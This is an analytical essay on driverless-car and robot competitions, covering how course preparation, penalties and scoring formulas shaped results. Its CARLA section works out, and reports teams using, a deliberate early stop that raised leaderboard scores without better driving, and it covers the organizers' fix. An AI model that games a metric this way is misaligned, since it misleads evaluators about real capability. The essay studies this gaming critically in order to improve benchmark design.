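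John Leonard, who led the MIT team, had not realized this would be an option. MIT had expected little access to GPS, which is unreliable among tall buildings and which an enemy can jam, so it built Talos to navigate mainly with lasers, radar and cameras, with GPS as a backup. Talos had more sensors and computing power than any other car in the race and finished fourth.

The winners may have fitted their cars to the course. DARPA's criteria included staying in lane and halting at stop lines, and a car with enough stored points can largely do both without recognizing a lane or a painted line. A roadside judge could not see the difference, which would appear only on a street that nobody had prepared. Urmson and colleagues accept that a stored model of the road may not be workable everywhere, but say that teams had shown it to work on a small to medium scale.

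The other reading is that the winners made sensible use of a map. Urmson and colleagues point out that city streets seldom change shape, so a car gains little by working out the shape of each one afresh. DARPA itself supplied the coordinates, and every team could add to them. Boss also had to do more than follow a trail of points. For more than 16 minutes of the final, the system that located Boss relative to its road map estimated an error of over half a meter, with a peak of 2.5 m. The team thinks that without this system Boss would probably have spent significant time off the road or in the wrong lane.

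Preparation could also cause mistakes. Before a qualifying run in Area A, Boss's team used aerial images to redraw the lanes on its map but drew the inner ones incorrectly. The software then predicted that other vehicles were about to enter Boss's lane, which was one reason for the 20-second stop.

The teams competed fairly, since they broke no rule and hid nothing. But the winners showed only that they could keep a lane on streets they had prepared in advance, not on any street. DARPA could have separated these two abilities by leaving one street off the map or drawing it incorrectly. The stored points matter much less for right of way, because no map shows the order in which cars will arrive at a four-way stop.

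MIT's fourth place is weak evidence that its approach made it lose the race. Talos also struggled on a dirt road that the team hadn't prepared for, and it was in both documented collisions. Each team entered only one car, so there is no way to tell which of these differences mattered most.

Urmson and colleagues checked Boss against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations, and they warn that it is too easy to "teach to the test" and end up with a car that handles those situations but not a varied world. So they also let human drivers interact with Boss in ordinary traffic without a script. They say this can make a car more robust but cannot guarantee that it is correct.

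### How Talos and Skynet collided

The joint study by Fletcher and colleagues describes the MIT–Cornell collision from the perspective of each car. The cars were about to turn onto a one-way stretch of the main circuit, with Cornell's Skynet in front, followed by its chase vehicle and then MIT's Talos.

1. Skynet had worked out its lane by joining GPS points with straight lines, which cut off much of the lane in a sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up a good part of what was left. Small measurement errors kept making the way ahead look too narrow, so Skynet braked repeatedly.
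2. Skynet matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and registered an obstacle that did not exist. The false obstacle lasted only about two seconds, but the software concluded that the lane was blocked and reversed the car toward the stop line.
3. Talos had stopped behind the chase vehicle. A bug in its map-drawing software had made the lane 3 m too wide on the left, so it found room to drive past instead of waiting in line.
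4. Talos halted at the stop line, detected nothing coming from the left and entered the intersection.
5. Talos planned a path around Skynet, which it took for a group of fixed objects. To avoid false alarms, MIT had set the software to treat an object as moving only above 3 m/s.
6. Skynet's software found the way clear again, and the car moved forward at about 1.5 m/s. It ignored Talos, which was outside the lane that Skynet had drawn for itself. It began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact.
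7. Talos turned right to line up with its new lane. As Skynet closed the gap, Talos ran out of safe paths and began an emergency stop, keeping the steering from its last plan. It was moving at 1.5 m/s when the cars touched.

Both cars continued and finished the race. Talos had followed two rules that officials can verify, stopping at the line and checking for cross traffic, but its maneuver was still unsafe because it drove into the path of another car.

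DARPA's director told reporters after the race that officials had not decided which team was at fault. An observer at the roadside with a driver's handbook could not have seen any of the software causes. Even the people closest to the cars had trouble identifying them that day. A team member told Oren that a bug in a throttle controller had stalled Skynet, whereas the logs point to the false obstacle and the narrow lane. Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors, four in Talos and three in Skynet, and attribute all but the map-drawing bug to hard trade-offs.

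They also trace part of the behavior to the qualifying event. In Area A, a car had to get into its lane quickly because of oncoming traffic and the concrete barriers lining the course, and both teams had tuned their cars for this. The road where the cars collided was one-way, so there was no oncoming traffic to avoid, but both still hurried into the lane and converged on the same piece of road.

The teams' own accounts describe something close to overfitting to a course. A habit that helped them in the qualifying event did harm in a different situation in the final. But it was one of several factors, and the researchers did not rerun the event without it.

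### Cars that drove too slowly

Careful driving was also risky in the final. Early in the first mission, Oren heard on the DARPA staff's radios that officials had removed two cars, from Team AnnieWAY and Intelligent Vehicle Systems (IVS), for going too slowly and impeding traffic. They had been the most tentative cars in practice the day before.

If this is right, DARPA penalized obstruction, so a car could not avoid penalties just by driving very slowly. But DARPA did not require teams to drive fast, since the cars from Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania both finished and, by Oren's account, never increased their speed.

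However, the evidence for the removals is thin, because it rests on one reporter's account of radio traffic and part of the timing looks wrong. Oren places the removals before a traffic jam in which the University of Central Florida's car froze at a stop sign and Cornell's pulled out to pass. Fletcher and colleagues describe what seems to be the same jam, but in their account the IVS car drove into it, which would mean it was still on the course. DARPA says almost half the field was out by mid-morning for a variety of reasons. It mentions a truck that nearly drove into a building and a car that pulled into a carport, but no car that was too slow.

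### A Korean race with a violation count

A later race in South Korea has a published count for each team. Hyundai Motor Group runs a contest for driverless cars on city streets every two years. The 2021 final took place on November 29 in Sangam, a district of Seoul with many tall buildings. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2022) describe the winning entry, from their own university, KAIST, in *Design, Field Evaluation, and Traffic Analysis of a Competitive Autonomous Driving Model*. Twenty-three teams competed in a simulated qualifying round, and the best six raced each other in the final in electric Kia Niros.

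| Team | Time | Traffic violations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 11 min 27 s | 0 | 1 |
| CBNU | 13 min 31 s | 0 | 2 |
| INU | 14 min 19 s | 0 | 3 |
| INHA | 12 min 31 s | 1 | 4 |
| SKKU | 15 min 53 s | 1 | 5 |
| KMU | 19 min 2 s | 7 | 6 |

Lee and colleagues say that traffic violations carried critical penalties but do not give their size. In the table, INHA had the second-fastest time, but its one violation dropped it two places, putting it behind INU, which took 1 minute 48 seconds longer. If the organizers added time for each violation, the penalty must have exceeded that gap. They may instead have ranked teams by violations first and used time only to break ties, which would produce the same order.

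The table also shows little sign that teams gained speed by breaking the law. The fastest car had no violations and the slowest had seven. More capable cars are probably better at both driving fast and obeying the law, but six cars in one race are too few to establish this. The times are also so short that a car averaging one violation every four minutes would have about a 6% chance of getting through 11 and a half minutes without any. The table doesn't show what the offenses were, so a minor lapse and a dangerous one would count the same.

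KAIST's software had a setting from 0 to 1 for how aggressively the car overtakes. The team tried five values in simulation and chose 0.75 for the road. In the final, the car overtook other entries four times without a penalty. Lee and colleagues write that they designed the planner to obey traffic laws "at the critical penalty area", which is an odd way to describe lawful driving but may just be loose wording.

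As in Victorville, the winner had prepared for the specific streets. KAIST's car drove without GPS, which works poorly among tall buildings, but the team had built a three-dimensional map of the district beforehand and corrected its road map by hand. The team also tested in a simulator that reproduced the district. The car didn't need to recognize a red light, because the city's equipment transmitted each signal's state and the time remaining. Its clean record shows that it obeyed the lights when it received their state by radio, on streets the team had already mapped.

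## What changes when the course is known, partly known or withheld

The winners in Victorville and Seoul had both prepared for the particular streets they would drive on. How much such preparation helps depends on what organizers reveal and when. Some publish the exact layout months ahead, some hand out a route file two hours before the start, and some reveal nothing. Comparing these contests gives only rough evidence of the effect of secrecy, because the teams, tasks and years also differed. The few contests that gave the same teams both familiar and unfamiliar tasks provide better evidence.

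### Why a fixed routine wins on a fixed layout

People who have entered and designed robot contests for students report that the winners tend to be robots that play back a planned sequence of movements and sense very little. Engineers call this open-loop control. These people are drawing on experience, not a count of results.

Suppose a robot must collect five objects from a table, and the objects always start in the same places. One team programs every movement in advance, and its routine works in 90% of runs. Another team's robot looks for each object with a camera and finds it 95% of the time, so it collects all five in only 77% of runs. The camera robot is more capable, since it could clear a table it had never seen, but it usually loses. If the organizers place just one of the objects at random in one of four spots, the routine works in about 22% of runs and the camera robot still succeeds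 in 77%.

Short distances also favor the routine. Team Overbot's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) says that its desert vehicle's position estimate drifted by 2 to 4 m for every 100 m of pavement when it relied only on compass and driveshaft. At that rate, a tabletop robot would be 4 to 8 cm off after 2 m, an error that a wide gripper can tolerate. After the 212 km (132 miles) of the 2005 desert race, a vehicle could be 4 to 8 km off. It needs GPS to correct the drift, but with GPS it can play back a list of positions instead of a list of movements.

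Teams that know the tasks can also find ways around them. Sun, Falco and colleagues (2021), in *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions*, write that when organizers fix the tasks in advance, teams usually over-engineer their solutions or work around the rules. Von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues (2019), in *Robots Assembling Machines*, describe an early grasping contest in which the winning team stuck foam cubes to all the objects so that a robot too imprecise for the tasks could pick them up. They also mention the Amazon Picking Challenge, where robots could lift the vast majority of the items by suction, so the contest mostly tested object recognition, although the organizers had wanted to test handling as well.

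### A route file hours before the race

DARPA planned to keep the course of its first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, secret until two hours before the start. But Techdirt's *DARPA Grand Challenge Maps Revealed* (2004) reports that all the potential routes were public by early January, for safety reasons. Some contestants were angry because their rivals could program the routes into their vehicles. One company was offering to survey all the routes with lasers and cameras. Teams still didn't know which route DARPA would pick, so the course was partly known.

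Carnegie Mellon's Red Team prepared on the largest scale. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt et al., 2004) reports that the team collected about 650 GB of map data on some 50,000 square miles and recorded many of the possible routes by driving them with GPS. After spending about 1,000 hours correcting road maps by hand, the team gave up on fixing the whole region and built a system for correcting only the strip of desert that the race would cross, once DARPA revealed the route.

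DARPA handed out a CD about three hours before the race. It listed 2,586 points, each with a speed limit and a width, that marked out the corridor where the robots had to stay. The Red Team's software drew a path through the corridor, and 14 people improved the path section by section. The team's vehicle, Sandstorm, then covered 7.4 of the 142 miles, farther than any other entry.

The prepared path also did harm. At one point it ran about 1 m left of the middle of the road, and the software kept Sandstorm within a strip that narrowed to 1 m. Sandstorm had found the road with its sensors and was keeping to the right-hand edge of the strip, but as the strip narrowed, the software forced it left into a boulder. Two minutes later, a sharp corner in the planned path caused the software to discard its laser readings. Sandstorm followed GPS alone around a hairpin bend, cut the corner and got stuck.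 It had earlier hit three fence posts, but Urmson and colleagues blame those collisions on the steering software, which failed to steer around posts that the sensors had detected.

Team Overbot, which had withdrawn from the 2004 race, concluded that manual planning was "not greatly helpful". It also says that Team DAD, another entrant, privately admitted to doing little more than following the line between the waypoints as precisely as possible. This is hearsay from a competitor whose other figures are shaky. Team Overbot counts 20 teams at the starting line, whereas DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists 15 qualifiers, two of which withdrew before the start. But the claim is plausible because, by Team Overbot's account, the waypoints kept very close to the roads. Team DAD's vehicle reached mile 6.0, the third-longest distance, according to DARPA. If Team Overbot is right,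 a vehicle could get that far with little ability to find a road for itself.

DARPA scored conduct before the race but hardly during it. On the 1.4-mile qualifying course, officials deducted points for hitting obstacles, speeding and leaving the course. In the race, the prize was for the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. Sandstorm pushed against its third fence post for almost two minutes, knocked it over and drove on, with no penalty but the delay.

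In 2005 teams got the route file two hours before the start. It contained 2,935 points, with a corridor between 3 and 30 m wide and speed limits from 5 to 50 mph. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), who built the winning car, explain in *Stanley* that the limits protected infrastructure, the desert environment and the DARPA drivers who followed the robots. A car could look up each limit in the file, so obeying it took no skill at reading signs or judging danger. A car that strayed far outside the corridor risked disqualification. Officials paused a slower robot whenever a faster one caught up, so no car had to pass a moving vehicle. The file also removed the need to plan a route, so Thrun and colleagues describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at high speed.

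Many teams copied the file to their robots unchanged, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. The Red Team, which now had two vehicles, brought 13 route editors and three people to set speeds. They worked from a database of aerial images, elevation models and laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of driving in the Mojave, and at least four people checked each part of the route. In *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain*, Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) compare this to how a good racing driver uses knowledge of the course to slow down before rough ground.

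Both Red Team vehicles finished in about seven hours, and Stanley won in just under 6 hours 54 minutes. The Red Team's H1ghlander missed its target of 6.3 hours, which would have beaten Stanley by about 36 minutes. Thrun, who led the Stanford team, told Scientific American that one of Stanley's key advantages was software that sped up the car when its camera detected smooth road ahead. By his account, a car that adjusted its speed to the road as it drove beat two cars whose speeds people had set beforehand. But the cars differed in too many other ways for the result to show whether route editing was worth the effort.

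The improvement from 2004, when the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles, to 2005, when five finished, is also weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. Teams had slightly less time with the route file in 2005, so longer notice cannot explain the improvement. But they had 19 more months to work on their vehicles, and DARPA chose a different course. The late release made the route harder to memorize, but it favored teams with enough people to edit a 132-mile route in two hours.

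### Rescue robots and one surprise task

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals of June 2015, about two dozen robots attempted eight tasks from a simulated disaster. Seven were announced in advance, so teams could build copies and rehearse: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. DARPA kept the eighth task secret. Robohub, a robotics news site, reports that it was to operate a lever on the first day and to move a power plug from one socket to another on the second.

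Each task was worth one point, and each run lasted up to an hour. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) says that three teams scored all eight points in one of their two runs, so time decided their order. KAIST, the South Korean university whose car later won in Seoul, came first with a 44-minute run.

A perfect score included the surprise task, so the best teams could do something they had not rehearsed. Carnegie Mellon's robot CHIMP completed all eight tasks on the first day, when the surprise task was a lever, according to Scientific American. KAIST and Team IHMC, from Florida, did so on the day it was a plug. The two robots behind CHIMP on the first day scored seven points each, but their totals do not show which task each one missed. One surprise task per run is too little to measure how much rehearsal helped, and a lever may not have been much of a surprise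 to a team that had practiced on valves and door handles.

People also controlled the robots remotely, over a connection that carried very little data during most tasks. An operator who sees a plug through the robot's camera knows what it is and what to do with it, so the operator deserves some of the credit for the surprise task. Boston Engineering (2022), summarizing research on how people worked with the robots, says success depended on high levels of technique and training, and on simulating a movement before carrying it out.

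A later contest limited the operators' experience rather than withholding the tasks. Hauser, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, describe a contest for remotely controlled robots that ended in November 2022. Judges operated the robots after 45 to 60 minutes of training, while the developers could only watch. Teams therefore could not use months of practice to make up for a confusing control system, as they might have in 2015.

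Many robots failed even the announced tasks in 2015. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) describes advanced machines that could not get past a doorknob. Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that many robots fell while getting out of the vehicle. Rehearsal did not make the tasks easy, but it helped teams choose hardware suited to the tasks. KAIST's Hubo was a humanoid with added wheels, which made it steadier than a robot that could only walk. The course let a robot either walk over cinder blocks or roll through light debris. Hubo's wheels were the kind of special hardware that had worried Anderson and colleagues, although a real rescue team might also prefer a steadier robot.

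A fall affected the result mainly through lost time. If people had to pick a robot up, its team lost ten minutes of its one-hour run. The team also lost a point if the robot fell while getting out of the vehicle. With one ten-minute delay, KAIST could still have finished its winning run in 54 minutes with all eight points, but a second delay would have taken it past the hour.

CHIMP fell during its complete run but got up by itself and so avoided the reset. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, praised the recovery as what a disaster robot should be able to do. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the score doesn't account for the danger of the fall itself. A heavy robot that falls onto an injured person does harm even if it can get up again.

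Having two runs made risky methods more attractive. If a fast method completes the course 40% of the time and otherwise ends in a fall, a team that uses it twice has a 64% chance of completing the course at least once. A fall in the other run does not lower its ranking. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe the opposite strategy in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*. Their software checked for signs of a catastrophic failure, stopped the robot when it found them and let a human supervisor step in. They say that this worked, but the rules gave no points for a run without a fall.

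### Familiar and unfamiliar parts in one contest

The 2018 World Robot Summit allows a closer comparison, because the same teams faced announced and surprise versions of one task within a few days. In its assembly contest, 16 teams had robots build a belt drive from a motor, pulleys, a rubber belt and other industrial parts. Von Drigalski and colleagues, several of whom competed, describe how the two versions differed:

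| | Announced assembly | Surprise assembly |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot built | The standard belt drive | The standard belt drive and a version with new parts |
| When teams got the details | Before the event | The day before the trial |
| When teams got the parts | Before the event | Two hours before the trial |
| Scored trials | Two, the better one counting | One |
| Average share of teams' effort | 24.6% | 4.9% |

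Teams could choose among four difficulty levels for the surprise, depending on their earlier scores. At the hardest level, a chain replaced the belt and toothed sprockets replaced the pulleys, so the robot had to handle the parts in a completely different way.

Teams earned more points in the surprise assembly than in the announced one. But they could earn many of those points by building the standard belt drive, which they had practiced in two trials the day before, and the easier surprise versions required few changes. The team FA.COM, for example, reported spending none of its preparation on the surprise, yet its robot was the only one in the contest to complete a standard belt drive. It did so during the surprise trial, after 50 minutes and seven restarts. The announced assembly had allowed only 20 minutes, so teams had more time in the surprise trial as well as more practice before it.

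The surprise score is therefore a badly misleading measure of adaptability. Separate scores for the standard and new versions would have solved much of the problem. At an exhibition the next day, FA.COM's robot built the standard unit again in less than 20 minutes. This is only one robot, but it illustrates how much a robot can gain from one more day with a familiar task.

Few teams prepared much for the unfamiliar parts. In a survey after the contest, eight teams estimated how they had divided their effort, and three of them, including those that finished third and fourth, said they had put none into these parts. On average, the eight teams devoted almost half their effort to a simpler task, fitting parts to a board, which also earned them the most points. On the day, many teams handled the unfamiliar parts by guiding the robot to each new position and recording it, which gave the robot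 another fixed routine, prepared in a hurry.

SDU Robotics, the overall winner from the University of Southern Denmark, had a more flexible method. The team could update the robot's movements from digital models of the new parts and 3D-print new gripper fingers within a day. Cambridge Robotics came second in the surprise assembly but only seventh overall, so its total score may not have reflected how well it could adapt. Each team had only one surprise trial, so luck could also explain the difference.

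Von Drigalski and colleagues think the rules helped conventional robots that relied on fixed positions, because teams kept the parts between the two announced trials and could use them to refine those positions. The researchers suggest giving the harder tasks more weight. SDU Robotics wanted a later contest to reuse the same tasks so that people could measure progress. Both requests are reasonable, but they conflict, since repeating a task makes years comparable and also gives teams longer to tune their robots to it.

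The manufacturing track of the Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competition is a compromise between disclosing the task and withholding it. Sun and colleagues report that organizers give teams digital models of all the parts weeks in advance, then hand out altered models at the start of the event. This imitates a factory where a product changes between batches. If organizers scored the practiced and altered versions separately, under the same time limit, they could see how much each robot's score fell when the task changed.

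Safety was mainly a condition of entry at the World Robot Summit. Before a team could operate its robot, it had to pass a check that included an emergency stop button. The ranking then depended on the assembly work, apart from a few points for the judges' technical evaluation. One team, O2AS, reported that its collaborative robot arms, which are designed to work near people, sometimes could not push hard enough to insert a part, and it named their safety features as a possible cause. Those features would protect a person standing nearby, but in this contest they could only lower the team's score.

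### Searching a course that nobody has seen

DARPA withheld much more in the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021. Teams sent robots into mines, tunnels and other underground spaces to find objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. Teams did not know the layout or the positions of the objects before a scored run. They could practice in other tunnels, but they could not store a route through the scored course in advance, and GPS does not work underground.

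A report scored a point only if it named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 m of its true position. Without this limit, a robot could earn credit for recognizing a backpack after losing track of its own position, and a rescuer who relied on the report might search the wrong passage. A robot whose position estimate drifted as fast as Team Overbot's would be 5 m off after 125 to 250 m, so robots had to keep correcting their estimates from the surroundings.

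DARPA also capped the number of reports at 40, which stopped teams from scoring by guesswork. A report counted if it was within 5 m of the object, so one guess covered about 10 m of a straight tunnel. Without the cap, a team could have covered a kilometer for one kind of object with a hundred reports, or for ten kinds with a thousand, even if its robots detected nothing.

The cap on reports worked much like a limit on leaderboard submissions. A team that learns right away whether a report has scored can shift the coordinates slightly and try again, but under a cap each attempt uses up one of its reports. If the cap is higher than the number of objects, every team has some reports to spare, and a team that has found fewer objects has more. A team that has located only ten objects and has 40 reports can be wrong 30 times without losing a point.

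Teams scored points for correct reports, so safe movement counted only when it helped them find more objects. If a robot slid down a shaft, its team lost whatever it would have found afterward. With several robots, a team could reasonably send one into a dangerous passage and keep searching with the others if it got stuck.

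## One driving system scored under two formulas

In 2024 a team at the University of Tübingen ran its entry for the CARLA leaderboard on the same simulated roads twice, changing only when the car stopped driving.

The simulated car receives its route as a list of points up to 200 m apart and must drive through city, suburban and country traffic to reach the end. It meets prepared scenarios, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle or a construction site that blocks the lane. In the SENSORS track the car has cameras, radar, laser scanners and GPS, and the MAP track adds a detailed road map. The organizers provide one town for training the software and another, Town13, for checking it before entry (validation). They keep the town with the test routes secret.

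The contest became much harder with version 2.0, as Zimmerlin (2024) describes in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, a master's thesis from Tübingen. Version 1.0 had six types of scenario on routes of 1 to 2 km, and the best score rose from under 10 points out of 100 in 2020 to nearly 80 in 2023. Version 2.0 has 38 types of scenario and test routes that average about 10 km, and scores dropped back to single digits.

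### What each infraction costs

In the driving score, the penalty factor that multiplies route completion starts at 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the number by which each infraction multiplies that factor:

- hitting a pedestrian: 0.50
- hitting another vehicle: 0.60
- hitting a fixed object: 0.65
- running a red light, or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle: 0.70
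- running a stop sign: 0.80

A car that finishes its route but runs one red light and one stop sign scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 56. The organizers rank entries by average score over all routes.

Running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49, which lowers it about as much as hitting one pedestrian does. Running three stop signs (0.51) has almost the same effect. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian and runs two red lights on every route, and its team has time to fix only one of these faults. To raise its score, the team has no reason to fix the pedestrian fault first. The organizers may have wanted a heavy penalty for running red lights, since that can kill someone too, but the total score does not show which kind of infraction lowered it.

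The list also omits some traffic laws. A car loses points for driving much slower than nearby traffic but not for exceeding the speed limit, so it could speed on every road and still score 100.

Multiplying the penalties lowers scores much more on long routes than on short ones. In Zimmerlin's example, a car hits another vehicle in one scenario out of five and does nothing else wrong. On routes with a single scenario, it would average 92 points. The validation routes contain 93 scenarios on average, so the car would have about 19 collisions on each and score 0.006 points, even if it always reached the end.

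### Where the score peaks

When a car collects infractions this fast, it can raise its score by giving up early, and Zimmerlin worked out when. Let L be the length of the route in kilometers and x the share of it that the car drives. Let I be the average factor by which the car's infractions multiply its score in each kilometer. After Lx kilometers the penalty factor is about I^(Lx), so the expected score is

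100 · x · I^(Lx)

Completion grows in proportion to distance while the penalty factor shrinks exponentially. The derivative is zero where 1 + Lx · ln I = 0, so the score peaks at

x = −1 / (L · ln I)

If this comes to 1 or more, the car should finish the route.

Zimmerlin estimated I at 0.43 from validation runs, and the test routes averaged 10.295 km. The natural logarithm of 0.43 is −0.844, so x is 0.115. A car therefore maximizes its expected score, at 4.2, by stopping after about 1.2 km. Driving the whole route at the same infraction rate would score about 0.02.

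When the car has driven 1 km, another 100 m raises its completion by 10% and lowers its penalty factor by 8%, so driving on raises its score. At 2 km, another 100 m raises completion by only 5% but still lowers the penalty factor by 8%, so the car would score higher by stopping.

The best stopping distance, −1/ln I, doesn't depend on the length of the route. On a 10.3 km route, stopping early raises the score if I is below 0.907, a value that corresponds to an average of about two vehicle collisions per route and no other infractions. On a 1.5 km route, I would have to be below about 0.51. So a formula that works tolerably on short routes can become exploitable when organizers lengthen them.

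Zimmerlin's derivation assumes that infractions build up smoothly, which is only roughly true. If the infractions were all vehicle collisions that happened at random, at the rate that gives I = 0.43, the average score would peak at about 1.5 km. Some runs would avoid collisions by luck and raise the average for longer distances.

### The same car with and without the stop

In its contest entry, the Tübingen team set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km. The team had calculated 1.2 km but chose a longer distance because early leaderboard results suggested that the secret routes had fewer scenarios per kilometer than the validation routes. Once the car had stood still for 180 seconds, the simulator ended the route, with no penalty except the lost completion. The organizers check for slow driving each time a car completes a quarter of its route, so a car that stops 1.5 km into a 10 km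 route doesn't reach the first check.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, tested the effect on the 20 validation routes in Town13. Their car used TransFuser++, a neural network that learns to drive by imitating an expert program. They trained one version with data from Town13 and another without it. The results are averages of three evaluations:

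| Town13 in training | Stops early | Route completion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 68.5% | 0.96 |
| Yes | Yes | 11.5% | 5.10 |
| No | No | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| No | Yes | 10.9% | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score of the car trained on Town13 by more than five, though it drove no better. (The paper gives the stopping distance as 1 km, but 11.5% of an average validation route is 1.4 km, which is closer to the contest setting.)

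The score of the car that had not trained on Town13 is the fairer measure of driving in a new place, and stopping early more than tripled that score too. Stopping early added 2.7 points, more than the 1.4 points that training on Town13 added to a car that stopped early.

For cars that kept driving, the score did not reflect the benefit of training on the town. The car trained on Town13 completed 69% of the route, compared with 50% for the car not trained there, and had a milder penalty per kilometer. Its score was still slightly lower because it drove farther and so collected more infractions.

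Zimmerlin and colleagues warn that identical cars submitted repeatedly to the official leaderboard got scores more than a point apart, so the difference between 0.96 and 1.08 is not evidence that the unfamiliar car drove better. The gains from stopping early, 2.7 and 4.1 points, are probably too large to be due to chance. The team's official results also left out some routes because of technical problems. Zimmerlin and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone draws strong conclusions.

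A car could in principle score well without stopping. The expert program, which reads other road users' positions directly from the simulator, completed 92% of the validation routes and scored 40. Route length mattered even more than the stopping trick. TransFuser++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive, a separate benchmark with 220 routes of about 150 m and one scenario each, though it had trained in the same towns.

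The early stop was rule-gaming, since the formula permitted it and the driving did not improve. The Tübingen car hit another vehicle about every 800 m on the test routes, so stopping early could be defended as prudent. But it stopped at a fixed distance, regardless of the danger around it, and may have been left standing in a traffic lane. Zimmerlin and colleagues also describe their own entry as gaming the rules, and they published the method with a proposed remedy.

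### How the winner chose its distance

The 2024 challenge drew 40 teams and 280 submissions. The team LLM4AD was overall champion, with 6.9 points in the SENSORS track, according to @MattRoweEAIF (2024) in *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* The Tübingen team came second in the SENSORS track and first in the MAP track.

The champion stopped early as well. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, explain that their car stopped once it had covered a set distance and its steering was nearly straight. They added the steering condition so that the car would not halt in the middle of an intersection, where others might crash into it. They tried four distances on the official test routes:

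| Stopping distance | Official driving score |
|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 3.93 |
| 1.8 km | 4.49 |
| 2.1 km | 6.87 |
| 2.4 km | 6.35 |

The organizers had withheld the routes, but the teams could still learn about them from the scores. Renz and colleagues could see which stopping distance suited the routes, and the Tübingen team could infer how densely the organizers had packed the scenarios.

Much of the score difference between 2.1 and 2.4 km was noise. Renz and colleagues submitted the same model three times at each distance, and it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3 at 2.1 km (average 5.9) and 6.3, 6.3 and 4.8 at 2.4 km (average 5.8). The Tübingen car scored 5.18 in the same track, so on a less lucky run the winner would have been only a few tenths of a point ahead.

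Zimmerlin and colleagues argue that every good entry must have stopped early, explicitly or implicitly, because none completed more than about 18% of the test routes. This is slightly overstated if it means every team stopped on purpose, since a car can also end its run early by getting stuck or lost.

CarLLaVA did not drive safely even over the 2 km it attempted. According to the official rates in Zimmerlin's thesis, it hit another vehicle about every 850 m. It ran no red lights, but the rates imply that it drove only about 37 km in total. Under the rule of three, which divides three by the distance driven without a violation, its true rate could still be as high as one red light every 12 km.

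### A penalty per kilometer

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalized driving score, which multiplies completion by I, the penalty per kilometer, instead of by the penalty for the whole run. The expected score is then 100 · x · I, where x is the fraction of the route completed. This score increases linearly with distance, so a car with a steady infraction rate always raises its expected score by driving farther.

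The drawback is that each infraction counts for less on a long route. A car that finishes a 10.3 km route and hits one pedestrian would lose about 6.5% of its score, compared with half under the official formula. In their own tests, Zimmerlin and colleagues divided every factor by five. The factor for hitting a pedestrian fell to 0.10, which raises the loss in this example to 20%.

In an earlier evaluation reported in Zimmerlin's thesis, the Tübingen car scored 0.70 points on the validation routes without the stopping trick and 4.81 with it under the official formula. The normalized score, with the harsher factors, reversed the order for the same runs, giving 5.02 without the trick and 0.98 with it.

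*PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopts the proposed normalized score for the long validation routes because a car with a constant infraction rate can otherwise lose points by completing more of the route.

### The organizers' revision

CARLA's organizers instead changed the formula in version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, so that ending a run partway would no longer raise a score. They acknowledged that participants had learned this tactic, and wrote that it went "against the spirit of the leaderboard" because participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving the car.

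Route completion still counts as before. The new penalty factor, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it, is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c · n)

Here n is the number of infractions of each type and c is that type's coefficient. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a fixed object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

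The new formula changes very little for a single infraction. Hitting a pedestrian still halves the score, running a stop sign still multiplies it by 0.80, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.71 instead of 0.70. The formulas differ more when a car commits many infractions. A car that finishes its route with ten vehicle collisions would have scored 0.6 out of 100 under the old formula and scores 12.5 under the new one. The relative penalties have also changed, so hitting a pedestrian now lowers the score as much as running two and a half red lights or four stop signs.

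The method that exposed the old incentive can also test the new formula. Let C be the sum of the coefficients that a car collects per kilometer. After Lx kilometers its score is about

100 · x / (1 + C · L · x)

The derivative, 100 / (1 + C · L · x)², is always positive, so a car with a steady infraction rate never raises its score by stopping.

The Tübingen entry's official infraction rates on the test routes work out to C = 1.1. Under the old formula, the same rates give I = 0.43, which matches the estimate from the validation runs. This makes it possible to calculate what one car would score under both formulas at different stopping distances on a 10.3 km route:

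| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 km | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 km | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 km | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 5.15 km | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| 10.3 km | 0.02 | 8.1 |

The revision removes the reward for stopping at a fixed distance, but it gives a car that crashes this often little reward for driving farther. Driving the second half of the route adds only 0.6 points, so a team that doubled the distance its car could cover, without making it any safer, would hardly move up the ranking.

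Stopping early can also still raise a car's score if the decision depends on its collisions so far. Suppose a car averages one vehicle collision per kilometer but drives the first 4 km of a 10 km route without any. If it stops there, it scores 40. If it finishes the route, it will average six collisions and a score of about 22. A team could program its car to stop after a lucky start like this, although only about 2% of runs would begin so well.

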